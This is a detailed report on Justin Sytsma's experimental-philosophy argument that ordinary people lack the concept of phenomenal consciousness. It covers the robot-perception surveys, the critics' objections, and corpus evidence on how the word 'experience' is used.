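# Justin Sytsma's claim that ordinary people lack the concept of phenomenal consciousness

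## The claim and the argument behind it

Justin Sytsma is an experimental philosopher at Victoria University of Wellington in New Zealand. Experimental philosophers run surveys and experiments on philosophical questions. Since 2009, first with the philosopher Edouard Machery and later with Eyuphan Ozdemir and others, Sytsma has argued that people without philosophical training generally lack the concept of phenomenal consciousness, which many philosophers think nobody could fail to have.

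Philosophers call a mental state phenomenally conscious if it has a felt quality or, as they usually put it, if there is something it is like to be in it. The standard examples are seeing red and feeling pain. Someone who looks at a ripe tomato can tell it from a green one, but the red also looks a certain way to her. Someone who stubs a toe feels pain as well as pulling the foot back and swearing. In *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2018) gives the contrasting example of someone who believes that Paris is in France but is not thinking about it. There is nothing it is like to have the belief at that moment.

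Chalmers coined the term "hard problem" for the problem of explaining how and why physical processes give rise to phenomenal consciousness. He thinks it is hard because a full account of what the brain does, from learning to verbal report, seems to leave unexplained why any of this feels like something. The meta-problem is to explain why we think consciousness poses a hard problem. Judging and saying that it does is behaviour, so it should have an ordinary scientific explanation. Illusionists hold that phenomenal consciousness seems to exist but does not, so we need to explain why it seems to. Phenomenal realists, including Chalmers, hold that it exists.

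Realists about phenomenal consciousness mostly say that we should believe it exists because anyone can tell that it does. Daniel Stoljar opened a 2006 book on the subject by setting aside the "phenomenological obviousness" of conscious experience, meaning that it is plain from how experience seems from the inside. He then named two facts about it that he thought needed stating. Chalmers wrote in 1995 that "there is nothing that we know more intimately", and Sytsma and Fischer quote this alongside several similar remarks in *‘Experience’, Ordinary and Philosophical*.

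Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage* (2016), is the most open about relying on obviousness. He defines phenomenal consciousness by example, listing things that have it (sights, pains, vivid emotions, dreams) and things that lack it (the growth of fingernails, the release of hormones, the idle knowledge that six times four is twenty-four). He then asks the reader to pick out "the most folk psychologically obvious thing or feature" that the first list has and the second lacks. In this literature, "folk" means people with little or no training in philosophy or consciousness studies, and a folk concept is one they already have and use, even if they have no word for it. Schwitzgebel grants that his strategy relies on the feature being obvious and commits him to "a fairly strong claim about folk psychology".

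These writers all hold that anyone who has conscious experiences can tell that they are phenomenally conscious. This report calls that view the obviousness claim. Even Daniel Dennett, an illusionist, took the concept to belong to the "folk theory of consciousness". Until the late 2000s, hardly anyone had asked ordinary people about it.

### The argument in steps

In *Phenomenological Obviousness and the New Science of Consciousness* (2009), Sytsma restated the obviousness claim so that survey results could count as evidence against it.

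1. Realists say that we should believe in phenomenal consciousness because its existence is obvious to anyone who has experiences.
2. If it is obvious in that way, lay people should have the concept, at least implicitly, and so should treat its standard examples, such as seeing red and feeling pain, alike.
3. Lay people do not treat them alike. (In experiments that Sytsma ran with Machery, they tended to say that a simple robot saw red and to deny that it felt pain.)
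4. So phenomenal consciousness is not obvious in that way, and this reason for believing in it fails.

The first step requires more than it may appear to. The salty taste of a potato chip is obvious to the person eating it, but Sytsma points out that phenomenal consciousness is obvious only if it is also obvious that the saltiness is a quality of a mental state. A person could find the red of a tomato obvious and take it to be a property of the tomato's skin, there whether or not anyone is looking. She would have noticed the red without noticing any quality of her experience. Sytsma suspects that most people think of colours this way.

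Sytsma turns to lay people because experts' reports are poor evidence of whether experience alone supplies the concept. Philosophers and consciousness researchers say that phenomenal consciousness is obvious, but it may seem so partly because of theory they absorbed from the literature. Lay people also taste, see and feel pain, but they haven't learned the theory. If experience alone supplies the concept, lay people should have it too.

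A realist can object to step 2 that something may be obvious once a person attends to it, even if she had no concept of it before. Schwitzgebel compares his method to teaching "pink" to a speaker whose language has no word for it, who will catch on after seeing enough pink things and enough things of other colours. If so, a survey of unprepared people is weak evidence about what they would recognise after ten minutes with his two lists. But Schwitzgebel also says that the category is already there in folk psychology and that the examples call it up. And if there is nothing we know more intimately, it would be odd for people to need coaching before they noticed it. Step 2 looks fair against the obviousness claim as realists have made it, though it is less of a threat to a more modest realist who says only that people can learn the concept easily.

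### The word, the concept and the experience

The claim that lay people lack the concept of phenomenal consciousness is easy to confuse with the claims that they lack a word for it or that they lack the experiences themselves.

Realists dispute the first. Schwitzgebel writes that "experience" often refers to phenomenal consciousness in normal English, and Chalmers also treats it as an ordinary word for this. Sytsma and Fischer checked samples of everyday American English and found hardly any such uses. Kevin Reuter, in *Experimental Philosophy of Consciousness*, a review of the field, sides with them and writes of the problem of a missing folk term. When people say that a boxer was knocked unconscious, they mean that he was no longer awake and responsive. In a database of conversations between young people and their caregivers, Reuter found "hurt" 4,348 times, "angry" 718 times and "itch"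 43 times. Words like "consciousness" turned up once, when a nine-year-old read aloud a story about a sick rabbit. This evidence does not settle whether people have the concept. In a 2020 passage that Sytsma and Fischer quote, Chalmers writes that most words in this area have several meanings, and that a concept can exist even if no single word expresses it. Sytsma's experiments allow for this by testing for an implicit concept, which would show in how people sort mental states, whatever words they use.

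The second claim is Sytsma's, and it is about people in general. Sytsma and Ozdemir (2019), in *No Problem*, call the concept "not widespread", which allows that a few lay people have it. The claim also concerns one general concept, which would cover colours, pains and emotions together. Chalmers has said that he is neutral on whether most people have that concept. He thinks that many or most have narrower concepts, of feeling pain or of experiencing colour, and that the most common puzzles about consciousness need only those. If Chalmers is right, much of what drives the hard problem could remain even if Sytsma is right about the general concept.

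Sytsma accepts the third claim only in a form that applies to philosophers as well as lay people, because he thinks that phenomenal consciousness does not exist in anyone. His argument would fail if the two groups had different experiences, since step 2 depends on their having the same ones. On his view, everybody sees tomatoes and hurts their toes, and philosophers have added a theory about what is going on when they do.

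The argument from obviousness removes a reason for realism about phenomenal consciousness, but Sytsma does not claim that it shows realism to be false. Sytsma and Machery (2011), in *On the Relevance of Folk Intuitions*, likewise describe their findings as undermining "a common justification" for the reality of the hard problem. There may be other arguments for phenomenal consciousness, which the 2009 article does not address. Many realists assume that such a central feature of mental life would have a folk concept and an everyday word. Sytsma and Fischer later went a little further and argued that anyone who accepts this assumption should treat the absence of such a word as some evidence against the feature's existence, though a realist can avoid that conclusion by rejecting the assumption.

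### Knobe and Prinz's corporation

The experimental debate began with a 2008 study by the philosophers Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz. They argued that lay people do have the concept of phenomenal consciousness, based on what lay people are willing to say about a company.

Knobe and Prinz gave people ten sentences about an invented firm, Acme Corporation, and asked them to rate each from 1 ("sounds weird") to 7 ("sounds natural"). Five sentences described states that philosophers do not usually count as phenomenally conscious, such as believing that its profit margin will soon increase or intending to release a new product. Their average ratings ranged from 5.2 to 6.6. The other five described states that philosophers do count, such as experiencing great joy or feeling excruciating pain, and their averages ranged from 2.1 to 4.7. In a further study, the researchers tried to isolate the feeling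 itself. People accepted that Acme "regrets" its recent decision (6.1) but not that it is "feeling regret" (2.8), and that it is "upset" about a court ruling (5.3) but not that it is "feeling upset" (1.9).

Knobe and Prinz concluded that people will say a company regrets something, but not that it feels regret. In their account, a lay person who hears "feeling upset" checks for both upsetness and phenomenal consciousness, and a corporation fails the second check because of what it is made of. Knobe described the study for general readers in Scientific American's *Can a Robot, an Insect or God Be Aware?*, alongside a 2007 finding that people credited God with thought, memory and planning, but not with pleasure, pain or fear. If untrained people everywhere make the philosophers' distinction without prompting, the obviousness claim has good support.

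### Burritos, lawsuits and the choice of a robot

Sytsma and Machery, in *How to study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness* (2009), replied that a company differs from a person in much more than what it is made of. For example, it has no body, so it cannot smile or slump in a chair. People might balk at "Acme is experiencing great joy" just because Acme cannot do any of the things that joyful creatures do, and they would not need a concept of phenomenal consciousness to balk for that reason.

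To show how sharply people register such differences, Sytsma and Machery had 22 students rate sentences about behaviour alone. "Acme Corporation is suing GenCorp" averaged 6.2, and "is eating a burrito with hot sauce" averaged 1.2. All five sentences about things companies do scored above 6, and all five about things only individuals do scored 2.0 or less. The gap was about as wide as when another 51 students rated Knobe and Prinz's original ten sentences.

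Knobe and Prinz anticipated this worry. A state's functional role is the pattern of its usual causes and effects, and they held that a company could have a state with much the same role as depression. For example, when cash runs low, a warning goes out and departments halt their projects to reflect on their mistakes. Sytsma and Machery replied that survey participants were unlikely to imagine such an arrangement at Acme. It is also unclear whether people think of depression so abstractly. They may think of symptoms such as lost sleep and headaches. "Acme Corporation has insomnia" scored 2.0, close to the 1.9 for "is getting depressed".

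The comparison between regret and feeling regret is harder to dismiss, because the company stays the same and only the wording changes. However, Sytsma and Machery noticed that the sentences without "feeling" also said what Acme was upset about or regretted, while the sentences with "feeling" did not. When they moved that extra phrase to the sentences with "feeling", the result reversed and those sentences scored higher than the others, though only the difference for "upset" came near statistical significance (p = .059).

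| Sentence about Acme | Without the extra phrase | With the extra phrase |
|---|---|---|
| regrets | 3.2 (Sytsma and Machery) | 6.1 (Knobe and Prinz) |
| is feeling regret | 2.8 (Knobe and Prinz) | 3.9 (Sytsma and Machery) |
| is upset | 3.0 (Sytsma and Machery) | 5.3 (Knobe and Prinz) |
| is feeling upset | 1.9 (Knobe and Prinz) | 3.9 (Sytsma and Machery) |

The phrase clearly matters, but "feeling" seems to matter too. In both columns, the sentence with "feeling" scores lower than its partner. When the phrase is present, the difference is 2.2 points for regret and 1.4 for upset. The comparison is rough because it is between different groups of participants, but it leaves Knobe and Prinz with more support than the reversal suggests.

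Sytsma and Machery's third study matched the wording properly. They described depression to 48 students as a useful pause after a setback, told them that Acme was in this state, and had a stockbroker conclude either that Acme "is depressed" or that it "is feeling depressed". The average responses were 4.1 and 4.0. This is evidence against reading "feeling" as a sign of phenomenal consciousness, although a sample of 48 could easily miss a moderate effect.

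Sytsma and Machery concluded that later studies can show that lay people have the concept only if participants ascribe states like pain to one agent but not to another that is described as behaving and functioning in the same way. People might well have the concept and use behaviour to decide when it applies, but an experiment in which the agents behave differently cannot show that they have it.

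The rule is hard to follow. A corporation is so unlike a person that any difference in people's answers may be due to differences in behaviour. An android such as Data from *Star Trek* is so similar to a person that people will probably attribute every mental state to him. Sytsma and Machery wanted something in between, a single agent with a body that could carry out a task which, in a human, would involve seeing red or feeling pain. They chose a fairly simple robot that does not look human, and planned to use identical wording to describe an ordinary man doing the same task. They admitted that this only reduces the problem, since people may still assume that the man can do things that the robot cannot.

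Asking philosophers the same questions could show whether the robot suits the purpose. Most philosophers have the concept of phenomenal consciousness and should use it, so if the robot is suitable, they should say that the man saw red and felt pain and that the robot did neither.

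## Experiments on what people say a simple robot sees and feels

In *Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience*, Sytsma and Machery (2009) carried out this plan by questioning philosophers and lay people about Jimmy, a simple robot with a video camera, wheels and two grasping arms. Jimmy's human counterpart, Timmy, is a normal undergraduate. The paper appeared in a journal in 2010 and is usually cited with that date.

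Participants read a short story about either Jimmy or Timmy. In the story about seeing, Jimmy or Timmy has to find the red box among a red, a blue and a green one and put it in front of the door, and succeeds. In the story about pain, the task is the same, but the red box gives off an electric shock and Jimmy or Timmy does not try to move it again. Participants then answered "Did Jimmy see red?" or "Did Jimmy feel pain?", or the same question about Timmy, on a scale from 1 ("clearly no") through 4 ("not sure") to 7 ("clearly yes"), and explained their answers.

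The average answers, which Wyrwa (2022) lists in *Does the Folk Concept of Phenomenal Consciousness Exist?*, all differed significantly from the midpoint of 4. Wyrwa thinks that many experiments in this field had too few participants, but that this one had enough.

| Question | Philosophers | Lay people |
|---|---|---|
| Did Timmy see red? | 5.90 | 5.98 |
| Did Timmy feel pain? | 6.44 | 6.15 |
| Did Jimmy see red? | 3.48 | 5.15 |
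| Did Jimmy feel pain? | 2.02 | 2.54 |

Lay people and philosophers agreed about Timmy, and they agreed that Jimmy felt no pain. But lay people tended to say that Jimmy saw red, while philosophers tended to deny it.

Sytsma and Machery base their case on this disagreement between philosophers and lay people. The philosophers said no to both questions about Jimmy, as people would if they answered each question by asking themselves whether there is anything it is like to be such a simple machine. Lay people said yes to one and no to the other, so they do not seem to have been asking themselves that.

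The philosophers' average rating for whether Jimmy saw red was almost a point and a half higher than for whether it felt pain, so people who certainly have the concept also treated the two questions somewhat differently. Lay people's average ratings differed more, by 2.6 points, and fell on opposite sides of the midpoint, as the argument requires. But a difference alone is not a sign that someone lacks the concept. Ratings of Jimmy's sight also varied widely within each group, with a standard deviation of nearly two points. The averages support a claim about what lay people tend to say, and some lay people may well have answered as the philosophers did.

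Wyrwa objects that two examples are too few to test for one general concept. Seeing red and feeling pain also have in common that they happen without effort and carry information that could matter for survival. Wyrwa wants experiments that also cover emotions, mental images, thoughts and the sense of self, along with mental states that philosophers do not count as phenomenally conscious. This is a good objection to anyone who claims to have found the concept in lay people, since lay people might treat two states alike because of any feature the states share. It is a weaker objection to Sytsma and Machery, who found that people treat two standard examples differently. Two examples are enough to show such a difference, provided that participants understood the questions as intended. Critics who raise the ambiguity objection doubt that they did, and suggest that lay people took "see red" to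 mean only that Jimmy registered colour information.

### Pleasant and unpleasant states

If lay people do not sort mental states by whether they are phenomenally conscious, they presumably sort them in some other way. To find out how, Sytsma and Machery asked further questions about smells and emotions. They proposed that lay people go by valence, meaning whether a state is pleasant or unpleasant for whoever has it. On this account, people deny that a robot feels pain because pain is unpleasant, but accept that it sees red because seeing red is usually neither pleasant nor unpleasant.

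Anger fits the valence account, because lay people tended to deny that Jimmy felt angry. Smells are a useful test of this account because they are all perceptions, like seeing red, but some are delightful, some are disgusting and some are neither. If the account is right, people should be more willing to say that a robot smelled something neutral than that it smelled something they love or hate. Sytsma and Machery concluded from their results that people's answers depend on valence.

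Wesley Buckwalter and Mark Phelan disputed this in 2013. They ran two experiments on whether a simple robot could smell things and feel emotions, and found that people's answers depended on what they assumed the robot does or is for, while valence made no difference. Buckwalter and Phelan concluded that the Jimmy results reflect what lay people believe about robots, not how they think of experience.

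If that is right, the problem is not limited to the valence account. Some people are born unable to feel pain but can see perfectly well, and saying so does not show that the speaker lacks the concept of phenomenal consciousness. A lay person who has the concept could likewise think that Jimmy sees but feels no pain, since Jimmy has a camera and picks out the right box, while nothing in its description suggests that its builders equipped it to feel pain. Sytsma and Machery can reply that Jimmy left the box alone after the shock, as a person in pain would, and that philosophers read the same description without concluding that Jimmy could see. But philosophers may have different beliefs from lay people about what machines can experience, and the 2010 experiment cannot distinguish this from a difference in concepts.

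### Red boxes and sore feet

Sytsma also gave up the valence account. In *Revisiting the Valence Account* (2013), he presented new evidence against it and proposed what he came to call the naive account. He had already suspected that lay people take colours to be qualities of things outside the mind, and he now extended this to pains. On this account, there is red on the box for Jimmy to see, but a pain would have to be in Jimmy's body, and people doubt that metal parts can have pains in them.

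To test this, Sytsma asked people about a woman who loses a hand in an accident. Some participants read that she received a hard, metallic robotic hand, and others that she received a soft, fleshy bioengineered one. Sytsma and Reuter report in *Experimental Philosophy of Pain* that participants who read about the fleshy hand were significantly more likely to say that she felt pain. When she lost her eyes instead, people were just as likely to say she saw red with robotic replacements as with bioengineered ones.

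Sytsma expected this result. If people think of pains as being in hands, the material of the hand should matter, and if they think of red as being on the object, the material of the eye should not. However, people may have assumed that a fleshy hand has working nerves and a metal one does not. If so, they were thinking about what each hand can do, much as Buckwalter and Phelan suggest.

Direct questions about the nature of pain provide better evidence. Most philosophers hold that a pain is a feeling, so two people cannot share one and there are no unfelt pains. When Sytsma explained this view to lay people alongside the view that pains are states of the body, most chose the bodily view. A majority also accepted that there can be unfelt pains.

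Sytsma and Reuter tested the point with stories about conjoined twins who share the lower half of their body. In one, the twins kick a rock and both shout "Ouch!" Of the 317 participants who passed a comprehension check, 68.5% said the twins felt one and the same pain. In another, twins called Johnny and Tommy drop a weight on their foot, and a nurse gives only Johnny a painkiller. When a doctor presses on the foot, Tommy cries out and Johnny says it doesn't hurt. Of 300 participants, 83.7% said that there was a pain in the foot and that the pill kept Johnny from feeling it.

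People do say "I have a pain in my foot" without meaning it literally, so Sytsma and Reuter tried stricter wordings. Agreement stayed at 84.0% when the answer said there "actually is" a pain in the foot, but dropped to 65.7% when it put the pain "literally in" the foot. A clear majority still agreed, though the drop suggests that some people had been speaking loosely. The painkiller story is also a limited example of unfelt pain, because Tommy feels the pain even if Johnny doesn't. Reuter and Sytsma concluded from later studies that lay people think unfelt pains are possible and quite common.

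Lay people also tend to accept that someone can hallucinate a pain. When Sytsma and Reuter asked 110 people whether someone could have a hallucination of a throbbing pain, 67% agreed and 19% disagreed. The average rating was 5.03 out of 7, compared with 4.50 for hallucinating a pink elephant. If pain is a feeling, hallucinating one should be impossible, since anyone who seems to themselves to be in pain is in pain.

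For colours, Sytsma relies on earlier experiments in which lay people again seemed to hold the naive view. Realists may find that easier to accept than the results about pain, since a person can think both that redness belongs to tomatoes and that seeing it has a felt quality.

The evidence on pain is disputed. Borg, Fisher and colleagues (2021), in *Pain priors, polyeidism, and predictive power*, favour a mixed view, on which the ordinary concept of pain can refer to something bodily or something mental. If so, a person might talk about the pain in her foot at one moment and about how much it hurts at another, and she could have a concept of pain as a feeling even if she often talks about it as something bodily. The naive account also needs an addition to explain why lay people denied that Jimmy felt angry, since anger, unlike a pain in the foot, has no obvious location in the body.

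In *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind*, Sytsma separates the negative claim, that phenomenal consciousness is not obvious to lay people, from any positive account of how they do think about mental states. The negative claim depends on lay people having treated seeing red and feeling pain differently, and that difference remained after the valence account failed to explain it. This is a fair defence as far as valence is concerned, but some other explanations of the difference would undermine the negative claim. The naive account supports it, because people who think the red is on the box and the pain is in the foot may never have noticed a quality of their own experience. But if Buckwalter and Phelan's explanation is right, people could have the concept and merely disagree with philosophers about robots.

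### Were the answers too quick?

Brian Talbot raised a different objection in 2012. He argued that people's answers about Jimmy came from fast, automatic thinking, which psychologists often distinguish from slow, deliberate thinking. A person might have the concept of phenomenal consciousness but not stop to use it when asked in a survey whether a robot saw a red box. On this view, researchers need to know what people say after they have thought about the question.

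Sytsma and Machery replied with three studies that used a revised version of the seeing story. They made the target box blue because a few people had apparently taken "sees red" to mean getting angry. They also removed language that made Jimmy sound human and had the robot repeat the task several times.

In one study, participants answered the question about Jimmy and then took the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short problems that measure how readily people override a tempting first answer. Most said that Jimmy saw blue, and their test scores did not correlate with their answers. In another study, participants took the test first, which was meant to get those inclined to reflect into a reflective frame of mind. Most of those who solved at least one problem still said that Jimmy saw blue. In a third study, Sytsma and Machery handed out the story on a very poor printout, because earlier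 research had found that people think more carefully when a text is hard to read. Most participants again said that Jimmy saw blue.

These studies tested only the question about seeing, but that is the right one to test because it is the one on which lay people and philosophers disagree. Given the results, people probably would not change their answer if they thought for another minute. The studies did not test what people would say after a long conversation about what seeing involves, and one correct answer out of three is a low bar for counting someone as reflective. Talbot's objection is weaker after the reply, though a realist who thinks the concept takes some effort to bring to mind could still hold a version of it.

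Brian Fiala, Adam Arico and Shaun Nichols had nearly the opposite worry, that the answers were too reflective. In their agency model, a fast process classes something as an agent if it has a face, responds to its surroundings or moves in a distinctive way. People are then inclined to ascribe many kinds of mental states to it, whether or not philosophers would call those states phenomenally conscious. Jimmy moves about and responds to instructions, so people should be somewhat inclined to say that it was in pain. Fiala and his colleagues explain the actual answers by saying that slower thinking overrides this inclination, because everyone in our culture has heard that robots cannot feel pain or emotion.

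Sytsma is willing to accept the model. If the fast process does not distinguish phenomenally conscious states from other states, then the distinction is not obvious in fast thinking, and his own experiments suggest that it is not obvious in slower thinking either. He and Machery also gave Jimmy another cue, a face with changing expressions on a computer monitor. With or without the face, people tended to say that Jimmy saw blue and felt no pain.

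The two sides disagree about what slower thinking should lead people to say. Fiala and his colleagues expected it to make people unwilling to ascribe almost any mental state to a robot, including seeing, and they supported this with an experiment on the wording of the question. Sytsma answered that the cultural belief is only about pain and emotion, so it gives people no reason to deny that a robot sees. That seems right, but if people deny that Jimmy feels pain because they have always heard that robots don't, we can learn little from their answer about how they think of pain in general. Sytsma's argument then depends mostly on their willingness to say that Jimmy saw red.

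### Repeating the experiment

Later studies have also found that lay people are willing to say the robot sees red. The XPhi Replicability Project, whose results Florian Cova and colleagues published in 2021, selected 40 studies in experimental philosophy to rerun, including the 2010 experiment. Lay people were again more likely than philosophers to say that the robot saw red. Sytsma and Ozdemir's 2019 cross-cultural study, which varied the wording of the questions, also found the original pattern in lay people's answers. Wyrwa rejects the conclusion that lay people lack the concept, but accepts that later studies support the original findings.

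## Whether the wording of the questions explains the result

People who say that a speed camera saw a car mean that it recorded the car, not that it had an experience. According to the ambiguity objection, lay people understood "Did Jimmy see red?" in much the same way, so their answers cannot show whether they have the concept of phenomenal consciousness. Sytsma and Fischer describe this as the most prominent criticism of the robot studies. Bryce Huebner raised it in 2010, and Anthony Peressini, Chalmers, and Fiala and his colleagues have offered their own versions.

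In Chalmers's version, everyday words for mental states have two readings. On the functional reading, "see red" means being in a state with a certain function, such as telling red boxes from green ones. On the phenomenal reading, it means being in a phenomenally conscious state. Chalmers thinks words for sensations, such as "pain", are more likely to suggest the phenomenal reading than words for perception, such as "see". He had already made this point in a 1996 book, and says it predicts the Jimmy result.

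Suppose a lay person has the concept and is sure there is nothing it is like to be Jimmy. She takes "see red" functionally and says yes, because Jimmy found the right box, but she takes "feel pain" phenomenally and says no. Her answers fit the lay pattern, even though she has the concept that Sytsma and Machery think she lacks. Philosophers say no to both questions because they are used to "seeing red" as a stock example of phenomenal consciousness. Sytsma and Machery's argument depends on lay people treating two phenomenally conscious states differently, but if the objection is right, lay people took only one of the questions to be about such a state.

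One of Sytsma's replies relies on the naive account. If lay people think that the red is on the box, they may have no idea of a further red quality in the mind, in which case "see red" has no phenomenal reading for them. But people can think that the red is on the box and still think that seeing red feels like something. Researchers have therefore also tried to answer the objection by changing the questions.

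### Choosing among four verbs

Fiala, Arico and Nichols suspected that participants said Jimmy saw red because the survey gave them no other way to report that it had registered the colour. Sytsma doubts this because participants could have picked a number in the middle of the scale, and when they explained their answers, they did not generally say they meant that Jimmy had registered the colour. But people rarely explain which sense of a word they mean when that sense is familiar, so their not mentioning it is weak evidence against Fiala, Arico and Nichols's explanation.

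Fiala and his colleagues tested their suspicion by asking people to select all the statements that seemed right from a list: Jimmy (or Timmy) "detected green", "saw green", "located the green box", "identified the green box" and "moved the red box". The last was false and served to catch careless readers. Of the 25 remaining people who read about Jimmy, 7 (28%) selected "saw green", compared with 16 (57%) of the 28 who read about Timmy. Fiala and his colleagues concluded that most people do not really think that the robot sees.

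Sytsma pointed out that the answers about Timmy are odd. Timmy is a normal human who picked out a box by its colour, yet barely more than half of the participants said that he saw green, and only 50% said that he detected it. Something about the list of statements seems to have discouraged participants from choosing these answers. Sytsma noticed that the statements with "detected" and "saw" mentioned only a colour, while the others mentioned a box. Also, "detected" always came first, so people who thought it meant the same as "saw" may have selected it without also selecting "saw".

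Sytsma ran four follow-up studies, keeping each change in the later ones. All the participants were lay people.

| Study | Participants | What changed | Said that Jimmy saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiala and colleagues | 53 | Original list | 28% |
| Sytsma's first | 90 | Lay people only, blue target | 42% |
| Sytsma's second | 100 | "Saw the blue box" replaced "saw blue" | Just over half |
| Sytsma's third | 85 | "Saw" came first and "detected" fourth | A larger majority |
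| Sytsma's fourth | 127 | "Detected" removed | A majority, significantly above half |

The rise from 28% to 42% was not statistically significant, but the rise from 28% to just over half was. In the fourth study, people could say that Jimmy had identified and located the box, and most still said that Jimmy had seen it. So they do not seem to say "saw" just for lack of another way to describe what Jimmy did.

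This is a good reply to Fiala and his colleagues, but not to Chalmers. Participants could select as many statements as they liked, and someone who takes both "saw" and "identified" to mean that Jimmy picked out the box would select both. Sytsma himself thinks that people treat "detect" and "see" as synonyms in this setting, which a critic could cite to support the ambiguity objection. The lists show whether people think "saw" is a suitable word for what Jimmy did, but not what they mean by it.

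### Peressini's experiencers

In *Blurring Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience*, Peressini (2014) questioned the use of robots. People may need to think of a robot as an experiencer, meaning something that has experiences at all, before they can make sense of asking whether it sees red. Peressini therefore tested how people think about experiencers separately from how they think about particular experiences.

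Participants first read an explanation of the term "experiencer", which Wyrwa quotes. They read that humans have an "inner life" and that there is something it is like to be each of us. They also read that thermostats, burglar alarms and bread machines can monitor their surroundings and respond at the right time, but that there is nothing it is like to be one.

Peressini concluded that lay people do have a concept of qualia, the philosophers' term for the felt qualities of experience, but that it differs from the philosophical one in being "physical rather than metaphysical". If he is right, lay people have something closer to the concept of phenomenal consciousness than Sytsma allows. But realists who think that the hard problem arises from common sense may not welcome the result, because people who already think of felt qualities as physical have less reason to wonder how physical processes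 could produce them.

In *Experiencers and the Ambiguity Objection* (2018), Sytsma replied that Peressini's data do not undermine the conclusion he and Machery drew from the robot study. Wyrwa, who otherwise criticizes that conclusion, also denies that Peressini's results are evidence against it. Peressini had taught participants the distinction between experiencers and other things just before asking about it, so he measured how they used concepts they had just learned rather than how they already thought about consciousness.

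That seems right about the obviousness claim. But the experiment may give some support to the more modest realist, who says only that people can easily learn the concept. Peressini's participants had just a short explanation to go on, much like Schwitzgebel's imagined speaker who learns "pink" from examples.

In *There is nothing it is like to see red*, Peressini (2018) argued that there is something it is like to be a whole creature, but not to be in a particular mental state. If so, we should not expect lay people to group seeing red with feeling pain, and their failure to do so would not be evidence that they lack the concept of phenomenal consciousness. But realists such as Schwitzgebel cannot easily use this defence, because they explain phenomenal consciousness by listing the mental states that have it.

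### Did Jimmy experience red?

Sytsma and Ozdemir replaced the ambiguous verb "see" with "experience", which many philosophers regard as the everyday word for phenomenal consciousness. If lay people have the concept but "see" does not bring it to mind, "experience" should be more likely to. People should then deny that Jimmy experienced red, just as they deny that it felt pain.

In their cross-cultural study, Sytsma and Ozdemir repeated the 2010 experiment and added four conditions asking whether Jimmy or Timmy "experienced red" or "experienced pain". Lay people tended to say that Jimmy experienced red and to deny that it experienced pain, so changing the verb did not remove the difference between the two states. Wyrwa thinks this study, like the original, had enough participants.

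Sytsma and Fischer report similar results from later work, including Ozdemir's doctoral thesis, *Empirical Evidence Against Phenomenal Theses* (2022). Participants read about physical and robotic duplicates of a person and tended to say that the duplicates could both see colours and experience sights and sounds. This suggests that people treat "see" and "experience" alike, but it is weaker evidence about whether they have the concept of phenomenal consciousness. Someone who has the concept could well believe that a duplicate of a person would be conscious, as many philosophers do.

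In *Is the hard problem of consciousness universal?* (2020), Chalmers expresses surprise at Sytsma and Ozdemir's result. In a passage Sytsma and Fischer quote, he accepts that "experience red" and "see red" are "less different than I thought". But he still thinks people have concepts of phenomenal states. He argues that "experience red", like "see red", may have a reading that does not invoke any such concept.

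Chalmers's reply is consistent with what he had already said about "see". But it makes the obviousness claim harder to test, since a realist could dismiss an unwelcome result for any verb by saying that people took the verb in the wrong sense. Sytsma and Fischer grant that studies like this cannot rule out that lay people have the concept. They think the studies show that lay people tend not to use it where philosophers would expect, and that one plausible explanation is that people do not use such a concept.

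Using "conscious" in the questions would probably be no better than using "experience". Sytsma and Snater (2021) suggest in *Consciousness, Phenomenal Consciousness, and Free Will* that in everyday speech "consciousness" mostly concerns being awake, aware and in control. They wanted to reconcile Sytsma's findings with research suggesting that people regard phenomenal consciousness as essential for free will. If participants in that research were thinking about wakefulness and control, their answers do not show that they have the concept of phenomenal consciousness.

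### How people use the word "experience"

Sytsma and Fischer investigated whether "experience" is the everyday word for phenomenal consciousness. They used the Corpus of Contemporary American English, which contains about a billion words from sources such as magazines, blogs, books and film subtitles. They drew 100 random uses of "experience" and 100 of "experiences" from its non-academic sections, and the same number from its academic section. For comparison, they took another 200 uses from articles published since 1990 in ten leading philosophy journals.

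They then sorted the uses with the help of dictionary definitions. They counted a noun as referring to one of the following:

- knowledge or skill, or the activity it comes from ("work a couple years to get experience")
- an event or situation that someone is involved in, such as a bad experience at a hotel
- something mental, such as an emotion, a sensation or a perception
- the shared past of a community.

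The researchers each classified the verbs in all the samples independently, and they agreed on the main category 93.1% of the time. They settled most of the remaining cases by discussion and dropped ten that stayed ambiguous, along with two duplicates.

| Source | "Experience" as something mental | "Experiences" as something mental |
|---|---|---|
| Non-academic English | 3.1% | 2.1% |
| Academic English | 13% | 5.2% |
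| Philosophy journals | 35% | 75.3% |

In non-academic English, 43.9% of the uses of "experience" were about knowledge, skill or their source, and 40.8% were about events. Of the uses of "experiences", 93.8% were about events. Only five uses of either noun outside academic writing referred to something mental, and even these had an academic or religious character. They included a quotation from a psychoanalyst, a professor's remarks on *60 Minutes* and a discussion of a central Sikh text.

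Philosophers use the words in the mental sense more often in articles on the philosophy of mind (65.5% of the uses of "experience" and 86.0% of the uses of "experiences") than in other philosophy articles (23.5% and 66.7%). The mental category is broader than phenomenal consciousness, so the share of everyday uses that refer to phenomenal consciousness is probably even lower than the mental share in the table.

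A realist could question where Sytsma and Fischer drew the line between uses about events and uses about the mind. When someone calls skydiving an exhilarating experience, she is talking about a public event, but also about how it felt. They classed such uses as about events. That category included a subcategory for the way an event strikes or affects a person, which made up 11.2% of the non-academic uses of "experience". Some of these may be closer to the philosophical meaning than the table suggests.

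Chalmers makes a similar point about the verb "experience". He says that one can experience disappointment or a concert, and that in his own English the word expresses a single notion of phenomenal consciousness in both cases. Sytsma and Fischer reply that a concert involves much more than seeing and hearing, and that Chalmers reads it as a series of perceptual states because he approaches it with a theory of consciousness in mind. Their reply is plausible, but they have little data on the verb. Their non-academic samples contained only 12 uses of it, three of which were about mental states.

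Sytsma and Ozdemir used the verb "experience" in their questions about Jimmy. Several dictionaries list feeling an emotion or sensation as one meaning of the verb, which suits "experience pain" well, but "experience red" is stranger English. The *Oxford English Dictionary* also records a use of the verb for inanimate things, with the example "Holland often experiences a degree of cold". A participant could have said that Jimmy experienced red and meant only that it came across something red.

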